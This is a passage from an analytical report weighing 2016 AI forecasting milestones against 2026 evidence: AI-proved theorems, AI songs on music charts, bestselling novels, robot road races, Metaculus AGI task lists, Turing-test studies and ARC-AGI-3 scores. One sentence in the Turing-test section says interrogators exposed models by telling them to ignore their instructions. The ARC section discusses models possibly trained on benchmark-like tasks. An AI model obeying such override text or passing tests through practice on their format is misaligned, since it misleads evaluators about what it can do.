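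The evidence that both results are correct is public, but outsiders mostly have to rely on the company's account of how autonomously the model worked. To check that account, they would need the complete logs, including the model's instructions and failed runs.

### "Routinely", "autonomously" and "generating the theorems"

The theorem item asks for more than a correct proof, and its conditions are best judged separately.

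One famous theorem wouldn't be enough to count as "routinely", but hundreds should be. Häggström describes each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts as solving a well-known and important open problem. By 12 November OpenAI had retracted three of them because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code, and they make up less than 1% of the papers without it. More errors may turn up, since five weeks is a short time to check that many papers. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues have serious worries about where this is leading, but they agree in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems".

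Labs announce the problems their systems solve but seldom list the ones they fail to solve, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate. To measure one, a judge would have to list open problems in advance and count how many the system solves. Requiring this for the milestone seems unreasonable, though, because professional mathematicians fail at most of the hard problems they try, and we still say that the good ones routinely publish theorems.

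The item also sets the standard at what top journals would publish "today", meaning in 2016, so the standard stays the same even if journals become more selective because AI has made theorems easier to produce. The theorems of 2026 easily meet that standard for importance. The Riemann proof in its present form is far too long for any journal, but the item requires publishable theorems, and shorter proofs, such as the one about invariant subspaces, don't have this problem.

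Whether these results were produced **autonomously** depends on how much human help the word allows. If a person may choose the problem and start the program, the 3-SAT algorithm qualifies, by Anthropic's account. If the system must also decide when a proof is finished, a formal checker can do that without a person. The Riemann proof fails under either reading, because Alpöge steered the work at an important point. Since the survey was about feasibility, one or two well-documented cases of a model working alone would be stronger evidence than a hundred collaborations. The present cases are plausible but not well documented.

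**Generating the theorems** is the least certain part. The best-known results of 2026 all answer questions that people had already asked, some more than a century earlier. Famous problems make good tests because everyone agrees beforehand that they are hard and important, but solving them doesn't show that a machine can choose a good question. A program can easily produce new theorems by generating true statements about whole numbers, but no journal would publish them.

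Some evidence suggests that models can do part of this. Alpöge's method also proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which covers a much larger family of functions, and writing any long proof requires thinking of many intermediate statements worth proving. But the generalisation was already a known conjecture, and an intermediate statement only has to be useful for the proof at hand. A mathematician choosing a theorem has to guess what other mathematicians will find interesting.

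On a strict reading, the theorem item has not yet been shown to be met, because of its last clause. It is probably still feasible, since a lab with a system that can prove hundreds of important theorems could very likely get it to propose some within a year. Proving them was probably feasible even within the survey's first ten years, which ended in June 2026. OpenAI's release came about four months later, but a task counts as feasible when it is less than a year away.

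A direct test would be fairly easy to run. A lab could give its system a field of mathematics rather than a problem, let it choose what to prove, and send every resulting paper to top journals without first picking out the best. Lean could check the proofs, so the referees would only have to decide whether the theorems were worth proving.

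## A hit song, a bestselling novel and a road race

Two items on the 2016 list depend on public taste. One was to compose a song "good enough to reach the US Top 40" and produce the complete song as an audio file. The other was to write a short story or novel "good enough to make it" onto the New York Times best-seller list. A third item, for a two-legged robot to "beat the fastest human runners in a 5 kilometer race through city streets", also refers to a public event, but the result depends on measured time.

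According to the medians AI Impacts published, respondents asked for dates gave the song and the race a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years, and the novel a 50% chance within 30 years. Respondents asked for probabilities were more cautious, giving the song a 27.5% chance within ten years, the race 30% and the novel 1%.

### AI-made songs on the charts

Most people use "US Top 40" to mean the first forty places on the Hot 100, the main American singles chart, which Billboard magazine compiles from streams, radio play and sales. AI-made songs have done much better on Billboard's many smaller charts.

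| Song and act | Best reported position | Human part |
|---|---|---|
| "Let Go, Let God", Xania Monet (2025) | No. 3, Hot Gospel Songs | Lyrics |
| "Walk My Walk", Breaking Rust (2025) | No. 1, Country Digital Song Sales | Unclear |
| "I Run", HAVEN. (2025) | No. 11, Spotify's US chart | A producer's singing, altered by AI |
| "Rubberz", Fenix Flexin (2026) | No. 58, Hot 100 | Disputed |
| "Did You Dream of Being an Adult?", MEOMURU (2026) | No. 1, Melon Top 100 (South Korea) | Lyrics and overall direction |

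Breaking Rust's first place is less impressive than it looks. The chart counts only paid downloads of country songs, and Backstage Country's *AI-Created Act Breaking Rust Claims Top Spot on Billboard Country Chart* (2025) mentions estimates of around 3,000 sales. At $1.29 a download, anyone could buy that many copies for less than $4,000. Nothing suggests that anyone did, but a judge shouldn't accept a result that costs so little to fake. Enlly Blue, another AI act, reached No. 15 on a similar chart for rock downloads, according to Mixmag Asia.

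The results of Xania Monet, an invented singer, depend less on a few buyers. VICE reports that the act also reached No. 20 on Hot R&B Songs and No. 30 on a radio airplay chart. The songwriter Telisha Jones writes Monet's lyrics and uses a music generator for the rest.

"Rubberz" seems to have come closer to the Top 40 than any other AI-generated song. Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated* (2026) put it at No. 58 in early August and called it the first AI-generated hit on the Hot 100. Flexin, an established Los Angeles rapper, had denied for months that AI made the song. Then the producer Medasin showed that a music generator called Treblo could easily reproduce its singing style, and that one of the song's audio clips had Treblo's former name in the filename. Treblo also released a detector, which rated the song "very likely Treblo". The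 company says the detector wrongly flags fewer than 1 song in 10,000. Treblo benefits from being linked to a hit, so its detector isn't neutral evidence, but the result agrees with Medasin's findings.

Catlin (2026) reports in *So, Uh, One of the Songs of the Summer* that Flexin then admitted using AI but insisted that it had nothing to do with the recording. Medasin believes that Flexin took a finished song from Treblo and layered his own voice over it to make it look real. If Medasin is right, the system produced a complete song, and the human additions were mostly a disguise. To settle the matter, a judge would need the original Treblo file and the instructions that produced it.

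The division of labour between people and AI is best documented for the Korean song. The Korea Daily's *AI music — '0 Copyright Fee' AI Track Claims #1 on Melon Chart* (2026) reports that two experienced producers designed the lyrics and overall direction and used AI for the melody, arrangement and vocals. The song spread as background music for short videos and overtook new releases by idol groups with organised fans. 快科技's *力压当红K-Pop女团！AI歌曲首次登顶韩国音乐榜* (2026) reports that the song took five months to reach the top, on 13 November, and had over 22.9 million plays.

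### Why good songs fail and weak ones succeed

"I Run" shows that a popular song can miss the charts for reasons unrelated to its appeal. Mixmag's *Jorja Smith's label condemns similarities in AI-assisted vocal on HAVEN.'s 'I Run'* reports that TikTok videos using the song had over 1.95 billion views. The producer Harrison Walker had sung it himself and used AI to make his voice sound female. The singer Jorja Smith's label complained that the result sounded like her. The song entered the British chart at No. 56 and was in the Top 10 in the next week's midweek update before the chart company removed it, according to Songfacts' *I Run*. Billboard withheld it from the Hot 100 after dozens of takedown notices, Complex reports.

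The milestone doesn't mention Billboard. The song reached No. 11 on Spotify's American chart, according to Slashdot's *Viral Song Created with Suno's genAI Removed From Streaming Platforms*, so a judge who accepted any national Top 40 could count it as a hit. It is harder to decide whether a song with a human singer underneath the AI voice counts as the system's work.

"Rubberz" had the opposite advantages. Stereogum's reviewer thought it "genuinely terrible", but it came from a known rapper, and the argument over whether AI had made it kept people talking about it for months. Flexin's publicists, Audible Treats, list endorsements from Justin Bieber and Tyler, the Creator, among others. The same recording might have drawn little attention if an unknown account had released it.

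It is hard to measure how much of a song's success comes from such things, because each song is released only once. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) got around this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They let 14,341 visitors to a website listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest were split into eight separate groups and also saw how often earlier members of their own group had downloaded each song.

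All eight groups started from zero with the same songs, but their charts differed. One song that ranked 26th among the visitors who saw no download counts finished first in one group and 40th in another. Quality mattered, since the best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well, but early luck had a large effect on the songs in between. The real Top 40 is like the chart from one of these groups, with advertising added.

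The number of attempts matters too. Mixmag Asia reports that AI generates almost a third of the music uploaded to Deezer, a French streaming service. If people release ten million AI songs, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the Top 40, about ten will reach it. Any of the ten would satisfy the milestone's wording, but a hit would be weak evidence of how good the system's songs usually are. The same problem arises when a lab fills a poker tournament with copies of its program.

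### Charts that exclude machines

Some charts now have rules against AI-generated recordings, much as the World Series of Poker bans electronic help. IFPI (2026), the international body for record companies, announced in July that songs on its charts must be "substantially human made" and use only authorised AI services. It is working to extend the rules to more than twenty other national charts. ARIA (2026), which runs the Australian charts, barred wholly AI-generated tracks from the end of August. Shortly before, an Australian producer had released a version of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" with AI-generated vocals and drums, according to I-100's *Australia’s music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts* (2026). That song wouldn't have met the milestone even without the ban, because AI didn't compose it.

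In Australia, an AI lead vocal disqualifies a song from the charts but AI backing vocals don't, according to RouteNote's *Can AI-Generated Music Enter the Charts?* (2026). Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026) objects that such rules ignore AI-assisted songwriting. The milestone requires the system to output the audio, so a song that AI wrote and a person recorded wouldn't meet it, even if the song reached the chart, as rules like these allow. If AI also performed the song, it would meet that requirement but be ineligible for the chart.

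As of late August, Billboard had not banned AI songs from the main American chart, according to RouteNote, although Luminate, the company that supplies Billboard's data, had begun labelling them. A future ban would make the 2019 version of the milestone, a song that "reaches" the Top 40, impossible to meet, however good AI songs became.

### What listening tests add

A blind test removes the influence of the singer's fame and publicity. In 2025 Deezer and the polling company Ipsos played three songs, two of them AI-generated, to each of 9,000 people in eight countries and asked them to identify the AI songs. Deezer announced that 97% couldn't tell the difference, meaning they misjudged at least one of the three. Guessing by coin toss would get all three right 12.5% of the time, so the listeners' 3% is worse than chance. Many must have leaned towards the same wrong answers, perhaps by assuming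 that any polished song was human.

The choice of songs also affects the result. *Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo and colleagues, 2025) found that people were better at picking out the AI song from a pair when the two songs were similar. An AI ballad is therefore probably harder to recognise when paired with a human dance track than with a human ballad.

Tests like these suit another item on the 2016 list, a song that "experienced listeners can't distinguish from a new song by Taylor Swift", but they are a poor way to judge whether a song could reach the Top 40. Many songs that sound human bore people, and listeners may replay a song they recognise at once as AI-made. A better test would mix AI songs with recent hits and ordinary releases, hide the source of each, and record which ones people chose to replay a week later.

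Even without such a test, the song milestone was very probably feasible by November 2026. MEOMURU reached first place in a large, competitive market without a famous singer, and Korean listeners aren't obviously easier to please than American ones. The people behind it wrote the lyrics, but language models can also write lyrics, and a well-resourced lab could surely combine them with AI-generated music within a year. The even-odds forecast of ten years therefore looks about right. On the stricter wording, the milestone remains unmet, as "Rubberz" fell 18 places short.

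### A bestselling novel

Book sales depend on the author's name at least as much as song charts depend on the artist's. In April 2013 a crime novel called *The Cuckoo's Calling* appeared under the name Robert Galbraith and sold about 1,500 hardback copies in Britain in its first three months. A newspaper then revealed that J. K. Rowling had written it, and it immediately became a bestseller. The text hadn't changed, so whether it was good enough for the bestseller list depended on the author's name.

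Buyers can also manipulate the list. In August 2017 *Handbook for Mortals*, a first novel by Lani Sarem, topped the New York Times list for young adult hardbacks. The newspaper removed it within a day, after other writers found signs that somebody had placed large orders at shops that report their sales to the paper. If a machine-written novel made the list, a judge would therefore need to know who had bought the copies.

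There seems to be no documented case of a bestselling novel written by AI. This is weaker evidence that the milestone is unmet than it would be for a robot race, because an author who used AI has good reasons to hide it. Flexin kept up his denials for months even though a filename for his song contained traces of AI use, and a typed manuscript may contain none.

The remaining evidence comes from reading tests. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had both language models and people with graduate training in creative writing imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. Readers compared pairs of passages without knowing who had written them.

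When the models worked from instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human passages, while ordinary readers were divided. After the researchers gave ChatGPT extra training on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passages as imitations and, by a smaller margin, as writing. Ordinary readers are probably the better judges for this milestone, because they buy most of the books on the bestseller list.

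The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence ran a more informal test in 2025, with four very short stories by established authors and four by ChatGPT. Readers of his blog gave the AI stories higher ratings on average. Eight stories are too few to show much about either the authors or ChatGPT, since one unusually good or bad story could change the average. The voters also weren't a random sample of readers.

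Both tests used texts of a few hundred words. A novel of 90,000 words is 200 times as long as the passages that Chakrabarty and colleagues compared, and it has to keep readers interested for hundreds of pages. A model could write excellent passages and still lose track of its characters or repeat itself. The milestone also allows a short story, which avoids much of this difficulty, but the newspaper ranks books, so the story would have to sell as a book.

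The tests show that prose style is no longer a clear obstacle, but not that a model can write a whole book that strangers would recommend to one another. It is still uncertain whether the milestone is feasible. A publisher could learn more by giving readers complete manuscripts, some by AI and some by novelists who later made the bestseller list, and recording how many people finish each one. If as many people finished the AI manuscripts, the 1% chance that the 2016 respondents gave for the first ten years would look far too low.

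### Robots in the Beijing half-marathon

The race item has much better evidence. In April 2025 the Beijing district of E-Town held a half-marathon (21.1 kilometres) for people and humanoid robots, with barriers between them. Six of the 21 robots finished. The fastest robot, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours 40 minutes, compared with a little over an hour for the fastest man. It fell once, needed three battery changes and followed a person who ran ahead with a signalling device on his back.

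A year later, a robot from the smartphone maker Honor won in 50 minutes 26 seconds, according to the Associated Press. That was about seven minutes faster than the human world record. Another Honor robot crossed the line first, in 48 minutes 19 seconds, but it was remote-controlled, and the scoring rules favoured robots that navigated on their own. About 40% of the robots navigated on their own. One robot fell at the starting line and another hit a barrier.

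The milestone concerns 5 kilometres rather than 21.1, so the table converts each robot's time to the shorter distance at the same average speed.

| Runner | Half-marathon | 5 km |
|---|---|---|
| Tiangong Ultra, 2025 | 2:40:42 | 38:05 (converted) |
| Honor, self-navigating, 2026 | 50:26 | 11:57 (converted) |
| Honor, remote-controlled, 2026 | 48:19 | 11:27 (converted) |
| Berihu Aregawi, human road record set in 2021 | – | 12:49 (actual) |

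At its half-marathon speed, the winning robot would finish a 5-kilometre race 52 seconds ahead of Aregawi's time. Doubts about the course don't change this result, because the half-marathon would have to have been 1.4 kilometres too short for the robot to have been no faster than Aregawi. Batteries and overheating are also less of a problem in a shorter race, so the robot may be able to run 5 kilometres even faster.

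The separate lanes made the task easier because the robots didn't have to avoid a crowd of human runners. But the milestone's wording doesn't require a shared lane, and elite runners at the front of a race usually have plenty of room. The wording also doesn't exclude remote control. A person steering the robot would do part of what an AI system is supposed to do, but the self-navigating robot was fast enough without that help.

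The race milestone was therefore feasible by April 2026, just within ten years of the survey. Respondents who gave it even odds by then made a good forecast. A judge who insists on an actual 5-kilometre race against the world's fastest runners would still have to wait, but would probably learn little from it.

### When a test can replace the event

A judge can use a runner's time in place of a race because the time hardly depends on who else is running. Opponents may affect tactics, but they can't make a 12-minute runner take 13 minutes unless they get in the way. A song's chart position, however, depends on which other songs came out that week, who recommended them and what earlier listeners chose. The less a result depends on such things, the more safely a judge can replace the event with a measurement taken elsewhere.

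The real event is better evidence than a test when nobody knows how to reproduce in the test what matters about the event. People in a listening test have agreed to listen. A song on the radio has to hold the attention of somebody who is driving, and a panel's opinion may not predict whether it will. MEOMURU's 22.9 million plays are stronger evidence of public appeal than any number of favourable answers from paid participants.

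A controlled test, which can be repeated, is better when publicity can decide the event, when the organisers exclude machines, or when a judge wants to know what a system can do regularly. But somebody should first check the test on human work. Suppose a panel hears songs by people and marks as promising 60% of those that later become hits and 40% of those that flop. A pass for one AI song is then weak evidence, since it multiplies the odds that the song is hit material by only 1.5. If the panel hears 100 songs from the same system and passes 60, the result is about four standard errors above the 40% rate for flops. That is good evidence that the system's songs are more like hits than flops, which a single chart position couldn't provide.

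## Lists meant to define general AI

A system that can prove theorems may be unable to write a song or run a race. Some forecasters therefore combine several tasks into a single milestone and treat a system that can do all or most of them as evidence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with as wide a range of abilities as a person. Anyone judging such a milestone has to know how many tasks are enough and whether one system must do them all. Neither question arose in the 2016 survey, which treated each task separately.

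### Two questions on Metaculus

The forecasting website Metaculus has two well-known questions that define general AI by a list of tasks. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* requires a system to do four tasks that a typical university-educated person could do. *When will the first general AI system be devised* requires four harder ones, and Manifold has a prediction market that copies its title and tasks.

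| | "Weakly general" AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Questions | Score 90% on a robust set of Winograd questions | Average 90% on exam questions in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each |
| Problem solving | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT papers in the training data | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
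| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car, or something equivalent, from written instructions |

In a Turing test, judges chat with people and machines and try to tell them apart. The Loebner Prize was an annual contest of this kind. In an adversarial Turing test, the judges ask questions designed to expose a machine. A Winograd question tests common sense by asking what a pronoun refers to. In "the suitcase wouldn't fit in the locker because it was too big", "it" refers to the suitcase. The SAT is an American university entrance exam.

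Both questions require "a single unified software system", so four unrelated programs wouldn't qualify. Metaculus takes "unified" to mean, for example, that the system can explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe what it is doing in the game. Supporters argue that a system this integrated could do many other things. But the examples don't fully exclude a language model that hands the game to a specialised program and then describes the result, much as a model can hand a poker decision to a solver.

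In December 2024, the median forecast for the weaker list was 11 December 2026. By the summer or autumn of 2026, it had moved later, to 3 September 2027, according to Metaculus, with half of the probability between September 2026 and November 2029. AI had improved a lot, so the delay probably has more to do with the wording than with AI's abilities. The forecast for the stronger list was 8 November 2030 in the same snapshot and 15 April 2030 in early December.

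Critics of the weaker question say two of its conditions could keep it open however capable AI becomes. One is the limit on SAT papers in the training data. Developers train their models on much of the internet, which surely contains more than ten SAT papers, and they rarely publish their training data. The other is the Turing test, in which judges can expose a commercial model by asking for something its makers have trained it to refuse. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four tasks because it is the only adversarial one. The Loebner contest last took place in 2019, so no regular event will settle the matter.

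If a list requires a system to complete every task, failing one means failing the whole list. A system with a 90% chance of meeting each of four independent conditions has a 66% chance of meeting them all. If there is a 5% chance that a lab can prove how few SAT papers were in its model's training data, the chance of completing the list is at most 5%, even if the model does everything else perfectly.

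### Eight tasks out of ten

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes a bet between Gary Marcus, a scientist known for his scepticism about current AI, and Miles Brundage, whose StarCraft forecast came out "barely false". They agreed on ten tasks in December 2024, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; follow a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
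| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert |
| The most capable people | Write Pulitzer-quality books; write Oscar-quality screenplays; make Nobel-quality discoveries; turn published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check |

If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. At these odds, Brundage would need to be at least 91% confident (20 ÷ 22) for the bet to be worth taking. The 54 people who had answered Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* by January 2025 gave him a 17% chance of winning. Both men have promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the result only decides who chooses the charities.

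Brundage can still win if AI fails two of the ten tasks, but three of them require work of Pulitzer, Oscar or Nobel standard with little or no human help. He therefore needs AI to do at least one of those three, even if it does all the others. If AI had an independent 20% chance at each, the chance of it doing at least one would be 49%. The true figure might be lower, since a system that can't write a first-rate novel probably can't write a first-rate screenplay.

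The bet's rule on generality is looser than Metaculus's. Ten completely separate systems wouldn't count, but developers may adapt a system to each task at a reasonable cost. A panel of judges will decide whether each task was technically feasible with roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, so a task can count even if nobody has attempted it. This test is similar to the 2016 survey's definition of "feasible" but has a much tighter budget. The panel may consult anyone and take months to decide.

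Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* in September that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He is a party to the bet, and the panel may well be more generous. A footnote to the bet limits the proofs task to 20 papers that rely on results already in formal libraries, and the system must convert all 20. AI systems have since produced formal proofs as long as that of Fermat's Last Theorem, so this task is very likely feasible. The theorems of autumn 2026 also give Brundage a reasonable case on the discovery task, if the panel accepts mathematics and is satisfied that people contributed little. The film, novel and obituary tasks are hard to judge mostly because nobody has publicly tested whether current models do them reliably enough.

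Marcus and Brundage agree that succeeding at eight of the tasks would be strong evidence of generality. Succeeding at only seven wouldn't be strong evidence against it, because hardly any human could do seven. One reader objected that the prize-level tasks are closer to superintelligence than to AGI, and told Marcus that he had "probably got a good deal".

Other bets set the threshold much lower. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* proposed an even-odds bet that at most one event on a list would happen by the start of 2026. The side offering the bet would lose if any two happened, so the outcome depended on the easiest items on the list, whereas a rule that requires every item depends on the hardest.

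### Turing tests of two hours and five minutes

The Turing test appears on both Metaculus lists, but Alan Turing left many of its details open when he proposed it in 1950. Later versions differ so much that the same model can pass one and fail another.

The strictest well-known version comes from a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes by the end of 2029, and $20,000 is at stake, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all. The computer has to pass two tests:

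- **Verdict:** at least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- **Rank:** each judge ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people.

Even a computer exactly as convincing as the people would pass the rank test only 56% of the time. This figure comes from counting all the possible rankings, assuming that each judge in effect ranks the four at random. A session consists of at least three such trials, but the published rules don't specify how many the computer must pass. In a three-trial session, the same computer would have a 92% chance of passing the rank test if one success is enough, and an 18% chance if it has to pass all three trials. A committee will have to decide how many passes are required before the final session in 2029, and ideally before anyone knows which computer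 is taking part.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) used a much shorter version. An interrogator chatted with a person and an AI model side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which was the human. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, and the analysis covers 1,023 games. In some games the researchers told the model only to convince the interrogator that it was human. In others they also gave it the persona of a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and usually replies in fewer than five words. The table shows how often interrogators chose the model as the human.

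| System | Undergraduates | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen counted a system as passing if its rate was not significantly below 50%, which makes the test easier to pass with fewer games. With about 70 games, a rate has to fall to around 40% to fail, so GPT-4.5 without the persona passed among the online workers with 42%. But over both groups it won 50 of 141 games, more than three standard errors below half. The result for GPT-4.5 with the persona doesn't depend on this leniency, because 73% is far above half.

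The choice of comparison can also change the verdict. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which each judge talked to one partner at a time. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and real people for humans 67% of the time. GPT-4 therefore passes if the standard is 50%, but fails if the standard is to do as well as a person.

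GPT-4.5's success is weak evidence that it would pass the two-hour interviews in Kurzweil's bet. The median game in the 2025 study had eight messages in 4.2 minutes, and at that pace a two-hour interview would have about 230. If each message had a 1% chance of revealing the machine, it would go undetected through eight messages 92% of the time, but through 230 only 10% of the time. Its persona of a teenager who replies in five words would also seem strange in a two-hour interview.

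The interrogators in the study weren't very demanding either. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most accurate interrogators wrote something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions. A well-prepared judge would probably do the same.

Even so, forecasters answering Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning his bet in October 2025. A trader in *AGI When?* pointed out that developers have little reason to train a model to lie as persistently as the test demands, and that one of the two bettors may concede. A concession would settle the bet without showing that a machine had passed.

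### ARC-AGI-3 and its two scores

The ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of AI reasoning, tried to remove the advantage of prior knowledge. Its benchmark ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of short turn-based games on a grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal, so it has to experiment. Of the 135 games, 110 are private. The private games use largely different mechanics from the public ones, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

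ARC Prize scores each level by dividing a human baseline number of moves by the system's number and squaring the result. A system that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%, at which point the test stops it. Later levels count for more in the total score. A total of 70% could therefore come from finishing every level with about 19% more moves than the baseline, or from finishing only some of the levels very efficiently.

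*ARC-AGI-3* reports that humans can solve all the games, but a typical person might not be able to. The foundation had ten members of the public try each game and kept the game if at least two of them finished every level. It calculated each level's baseline only from the people who completed that level, so a typical member of the public would presumably score well below 100%.

At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The official test gave models no tools or extra software, since the foundation didn't want to credit a model for strategies that people had written for it. It had good evidence for this concern, because software that researchers had built around a few public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

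OpenAI objected that the official setup understated its models. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with that setup in July because the model lost its reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes a setup that instead kept the reasoning between moves and summarised long histories. ARC Prize replied that a common setup without such settings made comparisons fair.

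By September, ARC Prize was publishing scores for both a standard setup and an adapted one. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes, while the adapted setup lets it use its developer's own methods for managing memory. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra's best scores were 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one, which also cost less to run. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in the adapted one. ARC Prize's *Results* also lists models from Google and Anthropic above 97%.

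The adapted score is the better measure for a milestone about what the best AI systems can do. People taking the test remember their earlier reasoning, so a model that loses its reasoning after each move is at a disadvantage. The adapted setup contains no advice about the games, unlike the software that raised Opus 4.6's score to 97.1%. *ARC-AGI-3* defines beating the benchmark as matching human efficiency on private games the system has never seen. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels, but this result covers only the half of the private games that ARC Prize uses for commercial models.

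The standard score should settle a bet made in the spring about the official leaderboard, because the launch rules excluded extra software. ARC Prize also expects a future AGI to solve the games in the standard setup. A forecaster can avoid this argument by naming both the setup and the score in the question.

### What a completed list would show

The case for lists is that anyone can check them and a developer can't easily redefine them after the fact. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI declared the AGI era based on the 99.9% score. But the company's definition of AGI is about economically valuable work, and EconoTimes (2026) points out that neither score shows whether Astra meets it. With a published list, the public can at least see which condition a company has left out.

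Even when a milestone's conditions are written down, it can be unclear whether they have been met. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits ten forecasts its author made in January. She first thought that one had clearly failed, the prediction that AI couldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal, but on a closer look she found the result more ambiguous.

A more serious problem is that developers can train for a public list. They can have a model invent millions of similar tasks, solve them, and learn from the solutions that pass an automatic check. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that this happened, perhaps unintentionally, with the two earlier ARC benchmarks. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the ARC tasks' number-to-colour code, which the prompt hadn't mentioned, so its training data probably included many ARC tasks. Private games make such training less useful but don't rule it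 out, since a lab can generate new games in the same format. The rise from under 1% to 99.9% in about six months may therefore partly reflect practice at this kind of puzzle.

A specialised system may also score as well as a general one. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Tufa Labs won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using an open-source system that runs offline. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same in the standard setup, though on a different set of private games. A judge couldn't tell from the two scores alone which system can also do unrelated work, such as writing a legal brief.

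Requiring one system to do everything on the list is a partial answer. It makes it harder to prepare a system specially for every item, but it doesn't test abilities that aren't on the list. A system could complete the stronger Metaculus list and still be unable to learn a new job over several months, which most adults can do. In a very small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the first system to complete the list wouldn't deserve to be called AGI.

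One alternative is a scored profile. A definition proposed in 2025 uses the kinds of tests psychologists give people and combines the results into an "AGI Score" from 0% to 100%. By this measure, the systems of the time could do roughly half of what a well-educated adult can. The separate scores show weaknesses that a pass or fail on a list doesn't, but the total can hide them. If ten abilities counted equally, a system with no long-term memory could still score 90%, although it might be useless for most jobs. The definition reserves the term AGI for a score of 100%, so it also requires a system to meet every criterion.

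### Moving the goalposts

People who think AI is advancing quickly often accuse sceptics of naming a test that machines can't pass and then dismissing it once they do. For example, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* calls that score a reminder that the leading models were "not close to AGI", and says there is no reason to expect them to reach it within five years. By November 2026 the best score on the same benchmark was 95.8%. Anyone who treated the earlier score as evidence against AGI has to accept that the later one is some evidence for it.

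Passing a test and failing it needn't be equally strong evidence about whether a system is general. Suppose a general system would pass a test 95% of the time and a system with serious gaps would pass it 50% of the time. A failure divides the odds that the system is general by ten (0.05 ÷ 0.50), while a pass only roughly doubles them (0.95 ÷ 0.50). A sceptic can therefore consistently treat a failure as strong evidence against generality and a pass as weak evidence for it, but must give the pass some weight.

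Sceptics can also have good reasons to demand a new test. In the 2025 Turing test, ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s, did about as well as GPT-4o, a far more capable system. That result gives people on either side of the AGI debate reason to doubt that the five-minute test measures intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation describes the gap between AI and people as "definitionally a moving target". When it launched ARC-AGI-3, before GPT-6 Astra's success, it warned that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

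Optimists can shift the standard too, by choosing the easier version of a test after seeing the results. Kurzweil had a chance to do so in 2014, when contest organisers announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test by fooling a third of the judges. He rejected the claim, although accepting it would have helped him win his bet.

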